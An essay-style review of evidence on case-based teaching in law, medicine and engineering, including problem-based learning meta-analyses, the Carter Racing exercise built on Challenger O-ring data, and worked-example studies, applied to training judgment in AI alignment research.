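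For teaching alignment research judgment, these results favour exercises in which every learner writes down a choice with reasons and gets comments on it. In a large class taught by case dialogue, one student at a time explains a choice aloud while everyone else listens. ShadowBox is similar to the written exercises, except that its trainees compare their reasons with a panel's.

### Should law schools keep the method?

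The best-known recent defence of the case method is *Educating Lawyers*, a 2007 report from the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching. It criticized law schools for giving students too little experience of practice and professional ethics, but praised the first year as "an accomplishment of the first order". Pettys notes that it also said case dialogue seemed well suited to training the analytical thinking that lawyers need. But it recommended that professors make those analytical skills explicit, and Miller and Charles took up that recommendation in *Meeting the Carnegie Report's Challenge to Make Legal Analysis Explicit*.

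Defenders can also point out that law schools have used the method for more than 150 years. Even Wilensky (2023), in *Dethroning Langdell*, says it still dominates many classrooms, especially in the first year. But a teaching method can last for reasons other than how well it works. Moskovitz, in *Beyond the Case Method* (1992), points out that law professors learned by this method themselves, saw colleagues using it and found only casebooks to teach from. Pettys adds that it was cheap, because one professor could teach a very large class, and that schools liked its association with Harvard.

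Early supporters of the case method also argued that it holds students' interest. It may do so in the first year, but probably not for all three. First-year students certainly work hard, and in a survey that Cooper and Gurung cite, they reported reading for 31 to 33 hours a week. But the Carnegie report cited surveys in which students became less engaged as they went through law school, and it attributed this to repeated exposure to case dialogue.

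The hardest argument to test is that students learn skills a short multiple-choice test would miss, such as thinking on their feet or defending a position under pressure. This is plausible because the exchange about *Keeton* calls for both, but there is little direct evidence for it. LSSSE's *Learning to Think Like a Lawyer*, which draws on a long-running survey of American law students, reports that only about 20% of graduating students felt they had learned very much about solving complex real-world problems. Researchers have found that law students improve at one kind of everyday logical reasoning, but medical and psychology students improve at it too.

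In the pure form of the case method, the teacher explains almost nothing. Nobody collected good data on this form when it was common, and Pettys calls it virtually extinct. Defenders could say, perhaps correctly, that modern studies don't test the real method, but that isn't evidence for the pure form.

Cox, in *Kill 1L* (2025), goes furthest, arguing for abolishing the standard first-year curriculum, known as 1L. Cox thinks the Carnegie report was wrong about the part of law school it praised most, and that the first year teaches habits of thought that students later have to unlearn. In Cox's survey of American law schools, at least 99% required contracts, torts and civil procedure in the first year, while only 15% required a course on legislation and regulation. Cox would combine contracts, torts and property in one course, give statutes and regulations as much attention as judge-made law,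 and teach civil procedure or criminal law partly through a simulation.

The survey is good evidence that first-year courses rely heavily on judge-made law. Cox bases the claim that this harms students on having watched them struggle with their first real clients, including some Cox had taught in the first year. Other teachers may well have seen the same thing, but it doesn't show that students would struggle less after a different first year.

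One criticism of the case method is that students get little practice in deciding what to do while the facts are still unclear, because appeal courts mostly work from facts that a lower court has already established. McMahon (2023) similarly complains that students learn to sort new facts under old rules and seldom have to ask what the best solution would be. The lack of practice with unclear facts matters more for research than for law, because an alignment researcher spends much of a project deciding which facts to go and find. Cases that copied the law school model too closely would leave out the choice of experiment.

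### What a court supplies

Law teachers have material that alignment teachers lack. A court must decide the dispute in front of it, and appeal courts often publish their reasons, sometimes with a dissent. A student who thinks New Hampshire should have turned Keeton away may have a good argument, but can look up what the Supreme Court held and why, and lower courts have to follow that holding. The teacher therefore doesn't need a panel of experts to produce an answer key.

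No institution can settle a question in alignment the way a court settles a question of law. *Nature* published the work on emergent misalignment, but Li and colleagues could still dispute the popular explanation of it, and they were right to do so with new measurements. A court's ruling settles what the law is, but it doesn't show that the decision was wise. Alignment researchers can sometimes run an experiment that shows who was right, as Rao and colleagues did with their apparent cure.

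A judicial opinion usually sets out what each side wanted and why one side lost. Alignment papers often leave out the argument that came before the result. They describe the experiment the team ran, but may not mention the ones it considered and rejected. Someone writing a hard case would often have to interview the researchers to learn about those options, preferably before they forget why they made the choice.

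## What has problem-based learning achieved in medicine?

Problem-based learning gives medical students practice in deciding what to find out while the facts are still unclear, which law students mostly miss. It began at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, where a medical school opened in 1969. The first dean, John Evans, had recruited local doctors and scientists who had disliked their own years as students. One of them said they only wanted students to get a medical degree and enjoy themselves on the way. They replaced separate courses and most lectures with small groups of students working on patients' problems.

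Within a few years, schools in the Netherlands, Australia, Israel and the United States had adopted problem-based learning, and several hundred schools now say they use some form of it. It spread well before there was good evidence on whether it worked. The first major reviews came out in 1993, when McMaster had been teaching this way for more than twenty years.

### One patient, two meetings

*Effects of problem-based learning* (Dochy, Segers and colleagues, 2003) takes its core model from Howard Barrows, who helped develop the method at McMaster. In this model, a tutor guides the group's discussion without lecturing.

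Suppose eight first-year students read half a page about a 61-year-old woman. She has been short of breath on the stairs for two months, her ankles are swollen by evening, and for the past week she has woken at night gasping for air. The students list what they know and suggest explanations, such as heart disease, lung disease or anaemia. Somebody points out that anaemia would explain the breathlessness on the stairs but not the waking at night. Most of the group favours heart disease, but nobody can answer when the tutor asks how a problem in the chest could make someone's ankles swell.

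That gap becomes one of the group's learning issues, the questions that members agree to answer before they meet again. They might also want to know why lying down makes the breathlessness worse, and which test would distinguish heart disease from lung disease. They then spend a few days reading, and perhaps go to a lecture or ask a specialist.

At the second meeting, the students put the explanation together. A weak heart lets pressure build up in the veins of the lungs, which forces fluid into the lungs. When the patient lies down, fluid from her legs returns to the circulation and adds to the pressure. Her kidneys respond to the poor blood flow by holding on to salt and water, which makes her ankles swell. The tutor may now hand out an ultrasound result showing that her heart pumps weakly. The students check whether their explanation covers everything on the page and discuss what they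 would do next.

*The effects of problem-based learning (PBL) on undergraduate medical students' critical thinking* (Abugri, Assibi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes PBL from case-based learning by students' control of the agenda. In case-based learning, teachers more often set the objectives, and students apply material they have already covered.

An alignment group could follow the same cycle with a puzzling experimental result, but its learning issues would be harder to settle. The medical students can use a textbook to find out why ankles swell, while a group that asks why training on insecure code changes a model's answers about marriage will find several papers with conflicting explanations. The method also needs a tutor for every group, which is a serious difficulty in a field short of experienced mentors.

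### Knowing facts and using them

Both of the 1993 reviews found a trade-off. Mark Albanese and Susan Mitchell concluded that students found problem-based learning more nurturing and enjoyable than conventional teaching, and did as well or better on clinical examinations and in their teachers' evaluations, but sometimes did worse on basic science examinations. David Vernon and Robert Blake combined 35 studies from 19 institutions and found that students in problem-based courses liked their courses better and did somewhat better in clinical work, while conventional students did better on the basic science part of the American licensing examination.

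Dochy and colleagues combined 43 studies of real courses in higher education. They separated tests of knowledge, in which students recall facts and the meaning of concepts, from tests of skills, in which students apply what they know. Problem-based learning improved skills by 0.46 standard deviations, so the average student taught this way would outscore about 68% of conventional students. None of the 25 studies that measured skills showed a significant disadvantage.

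The effect on knowledge was −0.22, but this result is fragile. Without two studies in which problem-based learning did very poorly, the effect was close to zero. Of the studies that found a significant difference in knowledge, 14 favoured conventional teaching and 7 favoured problem-based learning. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time. The disadvantage appeared mainly in the first two years of study, and students in problem-based courses remembered more of what they had learned.

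The same four researchers then classified tests more finely, by what students had to do, in *Effects of problem-based learning: a meta-analysis from the angle of assessment* (Gijbels, Dochy and colleagues, 2005). For the woman with swollen ankles, students might have to define heart failure in a test of concepts, or explain why a weak heart causes breathlessness at night in a test of principles. In a test of application, they would read about a new patient and decide what to do.

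| Review | What the tests measured | Effect size (positive favours problem-based learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon and Blake | Basic science, in the licensing examination | −0.18 |
| | Clinical performance | 0.28 |
| | Students' opinion of their course | 0.55 |
| Dochy and colleagues | Knowledge | −0.22 |
| | Skills | 0.46 |
| Gijbels and colleagues | Concepts | about 0 |
| | Principles that link concepts | 0.80 |
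| | Application | 0.34 |

The large effect for principles makes sense, since students in a tutorial spend much of their time explaining to each other how one thing causes another. Research judgment is closer to application, where the benefit was less than half as large. An alignment researcher who can explain why a comparison model rules out a hypothesis still has to think of that comparison in a new project. The three reviews drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviews would be.

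### After graduation

How students later practise as doctors matters more than their exam results. Gerald Koh and colleagues (2008) found 13 studies that compared graduates of problem-based medical schools with graduates of conventional ones. Koh's team separated doctors' self-ratings from ratings by observers such as supervisors, which was wise because doctors often judge their own ability poorly.

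Both kinds of rating favoured the problem-based graduates on communication, awareness of legal and ethical issues, continuing to learn independently, and coping with uncertainty. The result on uncertainty is the most interesting for alignment, where researchers can rarely wait until the evidence is clear, but a doctor can be comfortable with uncertainty and still make bad decisions. Koh and colleagues graded the evidence by how good the studies were and how often they agreed, so evidence they called "strong" could be for a very small effect.

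*Constructivist, problem-based learning does work* (Schmidt, van der Molen and colleagues, 2009) combined 270 comparisons between one problem-based Dutch medical school and conventional Dutch schools. The problem-based school's students and graduates did much better on interpersonal and practical medical skills, but only slightly better on medical knowledge and diagnostic reasoning. Diagnostic reasoning is the closest of these to research judgment, so the small advantage is rather discouraging, given the school's long experience with the method.

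### The reviews of 2025

Researchers have now published enough reviews of problem-based learning that others have begun to review those reviews. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Critical thinking and clinical skills by problem-based learning educational methods*, combined 13 systematic reviews and meta-analyses covering junior doctors and students of medicine, nursing and dentistry. They concluded that problem-based learning improves clinical skills and critical thinking, but that this finding needs more evidence. Amoa-Danquah and Carbonneau (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Reviews on Problem-Based Learning and Its Effectiveness*, reached a similar conclusion but found mixed results for theoretical knowledge. However, reviews of the same question tend to include many of the same trials, so a flaw in those trials will affect all of the reviews.

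Su, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 original studies in *The effectiveness of problem-based learning (PBL) in enhancing critical thinking skills*. Seven involved nursing students, and only one involved students of clinical medicine. Eight of the studies compared problem-based learning with conventional teaching, and their combined results showed an advantage of 0.98 for problem-based learning (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.77).

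The 0.98 is a mean difference, so it does not mean that the effect was very large. The 11 studies used seven different instruments. One common test of critical thinking has a maximum score of 34, while a common questionnaire on attitudes to thinking goes up to 420. A one-point gain means different things on the two, so the pooled figure has no clear meaning. Results also varied widely between the studies. I², the share of this variation beyond what chance would produce, was 93%. Only three studies were randomized, and Su and colleagues could not rule out bias in any of them.

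Other estimates are smaller. An earlier meta-analysis of nursing students, cited in *Efficacy of Problem Based Learning approach for teaching Evidence Based Practice*, put the effect on critical thinking at 0.36. *The effectiveness of problem based learning in improving critical thinking, problem-solving* (Manuaba, Yi-No and Wu, 2022) found no significant difference in critical thinking for first-year medical students.

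Alignment researchers who might use hard cases often have a degree and some experience, so doctors in specialist training are a better comparison than first-year students. *Evaluating the outcomes of problem-based learning in postgraduate medical education* (Mensour, Tran and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 studies of such doctors, but only three had both a control group and test scores from before and after the teaching. Those three included 184 trainees, 12 of them in one study. On average, the problem-based groups gained 0.13 percentage points more than the control groups. The confidence interval ran from −6.74 to 7.00, so either method could be better by several points. The 21 studies scored an average of 11 out of 18 for quality.

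In one of the three trials, Smits and colleagues randomly assigned 118 doctors training in occupational medicine to problem-based learning or lectures, one day a week for four weeks. The problem-based group later scored higher on indicators of job performance but was less satisfied with the course, so a programme that relied on feedback forms would have favoured the lectures.

### Why the results differ

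Part of the disagreement comes from who goes to which school. Students choose medical schools, and some problem-based schools picked applicants with particular personal qualities, so graduates who communicate well may have already done so when they arrived. Selection can also make problem-based teaching look less effective than it is. The Dutch problem-based school had fewer dropouts, so its final-year class probably included some weaker students whom a conventional school would have lost.

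The choice of test matters at least as much. A group that spends an afternoon on one patient covers fewer facts than it would in a lecture, so it is at a disadvantage on an exam of factual questions. The finer sorting by Gijbels and colleagues suggests that two researchers could study the same students and reach opposite conclusions because one asked for definitions and the other for explanations.

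"Problem-based learning" also covers very different kinds of teaching. At McMaster it was an entire curriculum. The courses that Mensour and colleagues reviewed ranged from a one-day workshop to weekly sessions over six years. In other studies, teachers combined it with simulations, seminars or time on the wards, which makes it hard to tell which part helped.

Some of the most impressive results come from small trials of such mixtures. *Effect of problem-based learning combined with seminar versus traditional teaching method* (2025) pools Chinese trials. In three of them, with 214 students in total, the new course improved the ability to analyse cases by 3.07 standard deviations. Taken literally, the average student in the new course would outscore about 99.9% of those in the old one. Teaching rarely has effects that large. More likely, the new course resembled the test, or the markers knew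 which course each student had taken.

Many studies ask students whether they have improved. Abugri and colleagues found eight studies of critical thinking and communication in medical students. Seven had no comparison group, and the improvements were mostly ones that students perceived in themselves. *Job requirements compared to medical school education* describes a survey of 1,159 Dutch graduates in which 83% of those from problem-based schools were satisfied with their training in communication, compared with 41% of the others. The higher satisfaction is a good reason to offer the courses, but it doesn't show how well either group talks to patients.

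### When to start

Teachers also disagree about whether beginners can usefully practise clinical reasoning (gathering information about a patient, working out what is wrong and deciding what to do). Experienced doctors seem to rely on illness scripts, mental outlines of how each disease usually appears. One argument for waiting is that students with no scripts have little to reason with. But students who learn diseases only as lists of facts may have trouble recognizing them in a patient, so there is also reason to start early with simple cases.

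Wark, Drovandi and colleagues (2025), in *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, reviewed 50 studies of many kinds of teaching, not only problem-based learning. Of these, 46 reported some improvement. They rated 33 studies high quality and only three low. Combining six randomized trials, they found an average advantage of 2.23 points, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 3.80. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because the trials' results were inconsistent (I² was 88%) and they again used different tests.

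When they divided the trials by stage of training, teaching in the clinical years, from the third year on, produced a significant gain of 1.89 points. Teaching in the first two years produced a gain of 0.32, with an interval from −3.99 to 4.64. This comparison has no clear basis, because their own list of studies doesn't place any of the six trials in the first two years. Two involved third-year students, three involved fourth-year students, and one did not give the year. Even taken at face value, the figures only seem to favour waiting, since the interval is wide enough that early teaching could work better.

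All three studies of first-year students, which Wark and colleagues left out of the pooled analysis, reported gains. In one, average scores rose from 57% to 70% after a virtual workshop. None of the three was a randomized trial, so the students might have improved anyway. It therefore remains unclear whether newcomers to alignment should start on hard cases at once or learn the main methods and results first.

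### Evidence on judgment

Diagnosis requires judgment because doctors must weigh incomplete evidence and decide what to look for next. The strongest evidence that problem-based learning trains this judgment is that students apply their knowledge moderately better afterwards. Most tests of application use patients whose diagnosis the examiners already know, while research questions often have no known answer. A doctor's performance also varies a good deal from case to case, so a good score on a few patients is weak evidence of general judgment. The studies of postgraduate training did not directly measure patient outcomes.

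Some narrower exercises have given clearer results than whole courses. In one trial that Wark and colleagues reviewed, medical students practised diagnosing skin conditions, reflected on their answers and received feedback from an expert. They became more accurate than students who had extra lectures or the usual clinic placement. In another study, students who used a deliberate reflection procedure diagnosed 49.7% of skin cases correctly, against 38.4% in the control group. Students also improved after a teacher helped them analyse their own errors. These exercises have much in common with the written law assignments and with ShadowBox.

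Even so, the results aren't consistent. Braun and colleagues gave students a structured way to reflect on their diagnoses, with or without feedback, and found no improvement in accuracy or speed. The students' errors came partly from settling on a diagnosis too soon and partly from gaps in knowledge, which reflection can't fill. *Teaching and learning clinical reasoning skill in undergraduate medical students* (2024) concludes that the evidence is too limited to recommend any particular teaching method. In one study, final-year students who played a simulation game set in an emergency ward scored higher on a test of key clinical decisions than students who attended problem-based tutorials.

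Group work can also hide how well each person reasons. First-year students who used a structured tool to generate and test hypotheses in small groups were much more likely than a control group to answer questions about disease correctly, but their accuracy fell significantly when they answered alone. In a group of eight, one person may supply the idea that solves the case while the others recognize that it is right, which is an easier skill. A teacher of alignment could check for this by later testing learners individually on a new case.

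Cases can give students false expectations. Scott and colleagues ran a day of simulated emergencies for final-year medical students in which the diagnosis was sometimes unclear. Students became disheartened when they couldn't reach a diagnosis, fixated on getting a definite answer, and didn't know when to ask for help. The researchers suspected that earlier simulations had led them to expect patients who matched textbook descriptions. Alignment cases taken from successful papers carry the same risk, because every puzzle in them has an interesting explanation. A useful set would include some anomalies that turned out to be noise and some that nobody has explained.

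## What do engineers learn from open problems and past failures?

Engineering schools teach with cases in two main ways. In project and problem courses, students work on something unsolved, such as a faulty circuit or a machine that doesn't exist yet. In failure studies, they examine a collapse or a meltdown and work out which decisions led to it.

### Students who choose the problem

Aalborg University in Denmark has organized its teaching around problems since it opened in 1974. Its undergraduate engineers spend half their time on semester-long group projects and half in taught courses, according to CEEDA's *Aalborg University* (2021). Each group of about six students defines an engineering problem, finds the materials and manages the work, with support from a facilitator. Until 2010, about a quarter of each semester went to courses attached to the project, according to an Aalborg University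 evaluation of its model. Students now take three separate courses, each with its own exam.

Medical students in a problem-based tutorial are given a half-page description of a patient, whereas Aalborg's students have to decide what is worth working on, the part of research judgment that Olah calls taste. Their semester-long projects are realistic practice but nearly as slow as real research, so they make that decision only about six times in a three-year degree, and they make it as a group.

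The effect of a whole curriculum of projects on graduates' judgment is also hard to determine, because students choose Aalborg, just as they choose medical schools, and those who choose it may already differ from those who don't. Comparisons within a single course mostly avoid this problem.

### A circuits course taught two ways

Yadav, Lundeberg and colleagues (2010), in *Problem-Based Learning in an Undergraduate Electrical Engineering Course*, followed 55 students through four topics. Only eight were majoring in electrical engineering. The instructor lectured on the first and third topics and used problem-based learning for the second and fourth. Students took a short quiz before each topic and again after it. Each quiz described a problem an engineer might face and asked what was causing it and how to solve it. Raters scored each of the two answers from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 8.

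| Topic | Teaching | Average before | Average after | Share of available points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws | Lecture | 2.93 | 3.33 | 8% |
| Operational amplifiers | Problem-based | 2.35 | 4.60 | 40% |
| Inductance | Lecture | 1.47 | 2.67 | 18% |
| Power factor | Problem-based | 1.69 | 4.00 | 37% |

Students gained an average of 2.3 points on the problem-based topics and 0.8 on the others. The first gain is nearly three times the second, although the researchers describe it as almost twice. The quiz is fairly relevant to research judgment, because finding the cause of a fault and choosing a remedy is closer to research than defining inductance would be.

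However, the instructor taught each topic in only one way, so the difference could come from the topics. Perhaps power factor is easier to learn than inductance. The instructor also wrote the quizzes, and asking the same questions twice is a weak test of transfer. Scores also varied more after the problem-based topics, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, roughly twice that after the lectures, so some students probably gained a lot and others very little.

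The later journal article, *Problem-based Learning* (2011), adds a survey. The students thought they had learned more from the lectures.

### Cases in mechanical engineering

In *Comparing the Lecture Method with the Case-Teaching Method*, Yadav, Shaver and Meckl (2009) of Purdue University designed a fairer comparison for a mechanical engineering course. Two instructors taught the same two topics. One used a case for the first topic and lectured on the second, and the other did the reverse, so neither method was used only for the easier topic.

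One case was about water hammer, a sudden surge of pressure that had burst pipes at hydroelectric dams and killed people, and students saw how a mathematical model could have predicted it. The other followed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hour by hour, with enough technical detail for students to calculate what was happening. Of the 86 students, 52% found the cases more engaging and 10% the lectures. But 57% thought they had learned more from the lectures, and 23% from the cases.

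The 2009 paper reports only students' opinions. Yadav, Shaver and Meckl (2010), in *Lessons Learned*, also tested the conceptual understanding of 73 students in two sections of one course. They found no significant difference between cases and lectures, though most students said the cases were engaging and added realism. Yadav, Vinh and colleagues (2014), in *Case-based instruction*, tested 70 students and found significantly better understanding after cases, though the students didn't think the cases had helped them learn more.

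One null result and one positive result are consistent with a modest benefit, or with a benefit that depends on the topic and the test. In the surveys, students in the circuits course and in the 2014 study misjudged which method had taught them more. Like the trial with doctors in occupational medicine, this is a reason not to rely on feedback forms.

### What the pooled studies add

*Two Decades of Project-Based Learning in Engineering Education* (Hidayat, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 studies that compared project-based courses with other teaching. The average effect on what the paper calls higher-order thinking was 0.315 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.50). With an effect of that size, the average student in a project-based course would outscore about 62% of students taught in other ways.

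Hidayat and colleagues mistakenly interpret the effect size of 0.315 as showing that projects account for 31.5% of the variation in students' thinking skills. With two groups of equal size, that effect size corresponds to only about 2% of the variation in scores.

The label "higher-order thinking" is also too strong, because 14 of the 16 studies measured it by test scores, course grades or grade point averages. One study concerned gifted students learning Scratch, a programming language for children, which is quite different from engineering. Individual effects ranged from −0.69 to 0.97. The largest study, of 834 students in an online course in Chile that aimed to teach critical thinking, found an effect of only 0.16.

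A broader analysis, *A study of the impact of project-based learning on student learning effects* (Zhang and Ma, 2023), pooled 66 studies of schools and universities and found that projects helped more in engineering and technology than in other subjects. The results varied widely (I² was 87%), and one test suggested that favourable results were more likely to be published. Zhang and Ma set this concern aside after calculating that it would take 2,546 unpublished studies to overturn their conclusion. Projects therefore probably have some effect, but the published average could still be much too high.

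The evidence on motivation is somewhat better. Wijnia, Noordzij and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Problem-Based, Project-Based, and Case-Based Learning on Students' Motivation*, found an average effect of about 0.50, with larger effects in single courses than in whole curricula. A short course of hard cases might therefore hold people's interest, which would help if they have to do it alongside their research.

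### Do failure cases improve design?

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who wrote *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), was the best-known advocate of learning from failure. When a bridge falls, engineers can learn which of their assumptions was wrong. They learn less from a bridge that is still standing, because it has been tested only by the loads it has met so far. Petroski also thought success could be dangerous, because engineers copy a design that worked and make it longer or lighter until something they could previously ignore can cause a failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had an unusually narrow, shallow deck for its length, and in 1940 it twisted apart in a moderate wind four months after opening.

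Norbert Delatte, a civil engineer at Cleveland State University, has done much to bring the study of engineering failures into ordinary courses. Delatte and Rens argue in *Forensics and Case Studies in Civil Engineering Education* that failures have substantially changed how civil engineers work, and that studying them helps students see where today's design procedures came from.

That argument is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that failure cases lead to better design decisions. Delatte (2014), in *Results from Implementation and Assessment of Case Studies in the Engineering Curriculum*, concludes from surveys and focus groups in courses at several universities that the cases help students understand their professional and ethical responsibilities, the effects of engineering and the need to keep learning. Bosela, Sutton and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Failure Case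 Studies*, used the same methods and found that students enjoyed the cases and believed they helped with the course material. Given what happened in the circuits course, it is hard to put much weight on that belief.

*Pedagogy for Learning from Failure Using CDIO Framework* compares two groups of marine engineering students, mainly on how well they tolerate failure and how they prefer to solve problems, and briefly on their marks. A more useful test would give students an unfamiliar design with a flaw similar to one they had studied, and count how many found it.

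### The Carter Racing exercise

Students in Delatte's courses know from the start that the structure will fail. In Carter Racing, a business school exercise by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, students must decide before they learn the outcome. A racing team has one hour to decide whether to run its car. *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021), the current version, renames the team. The team was $50,000 in debt after its last race. Since then, Goodstone, a tyre company, has given it $40,000, and it has paid a $15,000 entry fee, half of which it can recover by withdrawing. Goodstone is considering a contract worth $1 million a year if the car finishes in the top five.

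The engine has failed in seven of the team's 24 races because a gasket, a kind of seal, gave way. A mechanic suspects cold weather, and the forecast for the race is about 40°F (4°C), colder than any race so far. But a colleague has plotted the seven failures against temperature, and they are scattered between 53°F and 75°F. In the second part of Brittain and Sitkin's case, one of the owners has concluded from these data that temperature isn't the problem, but still calls the mechanic for an opinion.

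Some teachers have students act this out. One student's account, *Carter Racing* (2009), describes a seminar group in which students played a sponsor's representative, mechanics, a driver and the general managers, who had the final say.

The plot leaves out every race in which the gasket held. The figures are really those of the space shuttle. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had been able to inspect the boosters from 23 earlier flights:

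| Temperature | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

Someone who sees only the damaged flights sees four cool ones and three warm ones, which looks like no pattern at all. With the undamaged flights added, the damage rate is four out of four in the cold and three out of 19 in the warmth. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

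(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250.

Accounting for temperature changes the decision. A student who ignores it would put the risk of losing the engine at 7 in 24, or 29%, and might reasonably accept that for a chance at $1 million a year. A logistic curve, a standard way to estimate how a probability changes with temperature, gives a risk of O-ring damage above 99% at 40°F when fitted to all 23 flights. The exact figure is unreliable because the coldest of those flights was at 53°F, but the risk is clearly much higher than 29%.

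Teachers who use the exercise generally report that most groups decide to race, and that few ask for the missing races even when the teacher offers more information. These are classroom impressions, so they don't give a reliable percentage. The students who race have usually argued carefully about the data they were given, without asking how the data were selected. An alignment researcher who reads only the conversations in which a model lied could make the same mistake. If half of those conversations mention money, the researcher can't tell whether money is related to lying without checking how many of the honest conversations mention it too.

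### What the disguise does

If the case named *Challenger*, nearly everyone would refuse to launch, and the teacher would learn nothing about how they weigh evidence. The disguise prevents hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once you know it. In *Carter Racing Exercise?*, a public forum post, a former participant recalls that students learn the source only after they have decided. Anyone who searches for the exercise by name can find the ending in that post, so a new name for the team probably helps, at least for a while.

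Students who chose to race may conclude that they would have launched the shuttle, which isn't quite fair to them. A person can sensibly risk a racing team's engine and sponsor while refusing to risk seven lives. The engineers also may not have had the full data. *Challenger O-Ring Data Analysis* (Wujek, 1995) sets students a similar exercise but notes that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch, said the exercise's data were not available before the disaster. In one respect the students have an easier decision than the people who decided on the launch, because a broken gasket puts the car out of the race, whereas every earlier shuttle with a damaged O-ring had come home safely, which made the damage look tolerable.

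Carter Racing exposes a gap in students' reasoning better than it trains them to close it, because each student makes one decision and then discusses it. Franklin's *A Challenging Case of Data Analysis* adds a second decision. Students first decide using disguised *Challenger* data in a low-stakes setting, then receive more data and reconsider. The teacher can see who changes their mind and why. But because everyone is given the extra data, students don't have to notice that it was missing, and in research there is usually no teacher to supply it.

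## Should learners study a worked solution or try the problem first?

In Carter Racing, students have to decide before anyone explains what they have missed. A teacher could instead first show them how an analyst noticed the missing races and recalculated the risk, then give them a different case to try. Psychologists have studied this choice for about forty years, mostly in mathematics, and good experiments support both approaches.

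### Why an example can beat practice

The argument for starting with a solution comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. Working memory holds only a few new items at a time, but long-term memory can store a huge number of patterns, which psychologists call schemas. Someone with the right schema can treat a complicated problem as a single familiar item.

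Suppose a student has to find a from the equation c(a + b) = f. A beginner typically compares the equation with the goal, looks for a step that would reduce the difference, tries it and compares again. This search may well produce the answer, but it takes so much working memory that the student has little left for noticing what kind of equation it is. A worked example removes the search:

c(a + b) = f
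a + b = f/c
a = f/c − b

Sweller and Graham Cooper tested the idea in algebra experiments published in 1985. Some students solved every practice problem themselves, while others studied a solution to one problem and then solved a similar one. The students who studied solutions needed much less practice time, and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure. This matters for research judgment because a researcher's next problem usually has a different structure.

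Later experiments mostly confirmed the worked example effect. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average effect of 0.48. The effect was smaller when teachers also prompted students to explain the examples to themselves. This is slightly at odds with the written law exercises, which seemed to work because students had to give reasons. But those students also got comments on their reasons, which a prompt alone doesn't provide.

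Examples can also feel more helpful than they are. In *The variability effect in high and low guidance instruction*, Likourezos and Kalyuga (2019) taught quadratic functions to 68 adults preparing for university, then randomly assigned them to study worked examples or solve problems. The problem solvers rated their task much harder, at about 6.4 on a nine-point scale against 2.7, but the two groups' test scores were almost the same, at 39% and 40%. The experiment was small, and everyone had just watched a teacher solve problems on the board, which may have already taught them what the examples would have.

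### When examples stop helping

Someone who already knows how to solve c(a + b) = f gains little from reading the solution, and matching the printed steps to their own method may even hinder them. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas point out in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) that experienced technical trainees may learn less than expected from instruction that works very well for beginners.

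Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* discusses a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies, with almost 6,000 people, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. Beginners learned about 0.5 standard deviations more when they got more help, and people who already knew the subject learned about 0.4 standard deviations more when they got less help.

If this pattern applies to alignment, experienced researchers should attempt cases and skip the model solutions. But most of these experiments used tasks with a procedure people can master. Nobody has mastered a procedure for choosing the next experiment, so it's less clear when a researcher would stop needing examples.

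### Who owns the scooter?

The best test on less structured problems compared beginning and advanced Dutch law students. *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks* (Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which Nievelstein had already described in detail in *Learning law* (2009).

The 75 first-year and 36 third-year students each worked on two practice cases. In one, somebody hires a pair of skis and sells them to a second person, who gives them to a third. The students had to use the Dutch civil code to argue who now owned the skis. Nievelstein randomly assigned each student to one of four kinds of practice. Some solved the cases unaided. Others solved them with a list of general steps, such as picking out the relevant facts, finding the rule that applies and looking for exceptions. The rest studied fully argued solutions, with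 or without those steps labelled.

Everyone then solved a new case about a hired scooter, which the hirer gave away and the recipient sold. The markers scored the answers out of 100, using a law professor's scheme that gave more points for more important arguments.

| Practice | First-year average | Third-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Solving cases unaided | 11.0 | 46.3 |
| Solving cases with general steps | 9.5 | 27.8 |
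| Studying worked examples | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Studying worked examples with labelled steps | 59.6 | 86.0 |

Nievelstein and colleagues found that worked examples also helped the third-year students, who had scored about twice as high as the first-years on a test of legal concepts. Their explanation is that less structured tasks take longer to master, so examples stay useful for longer.

Without an example, the general steps did not help the first-years, and the third-years who had them did worse than those working unaided, though each third-year group had only nine people. Nievelstein suggests that students tried to follow the steps without knowing what to do at each one. A new alignment researcher might have the same trouble with checklist items such as "consider other explanations" and "choose a control".

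Without labelled steps, students who studied examples outscored those who practised unaided by about 2.6 standard deviations in the first year and 1.6 in the third. The differences are probably so large partly because the scooter case used the same rules of ownership as the practice cases. The students who had solved those cases themselves apparently never saw a model answer. They also spent far less time on the test. First-years who had practised unaided spent about eight minutes on the scooter case, while those who had studied examples spent about thirty. The examples may have partly taught students how much a complete answer should contain, which is useful but isn't the same as better legal judgment.

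The lack of a reversal among third-years is also limited evidence, because those who practised unaided scored only 46 and so had not mastered this kind of case. A reversal might still appear among practising property lawyers. The cases were also more structured than most choices in research, because the professor could say in advance which arguments deserved points.

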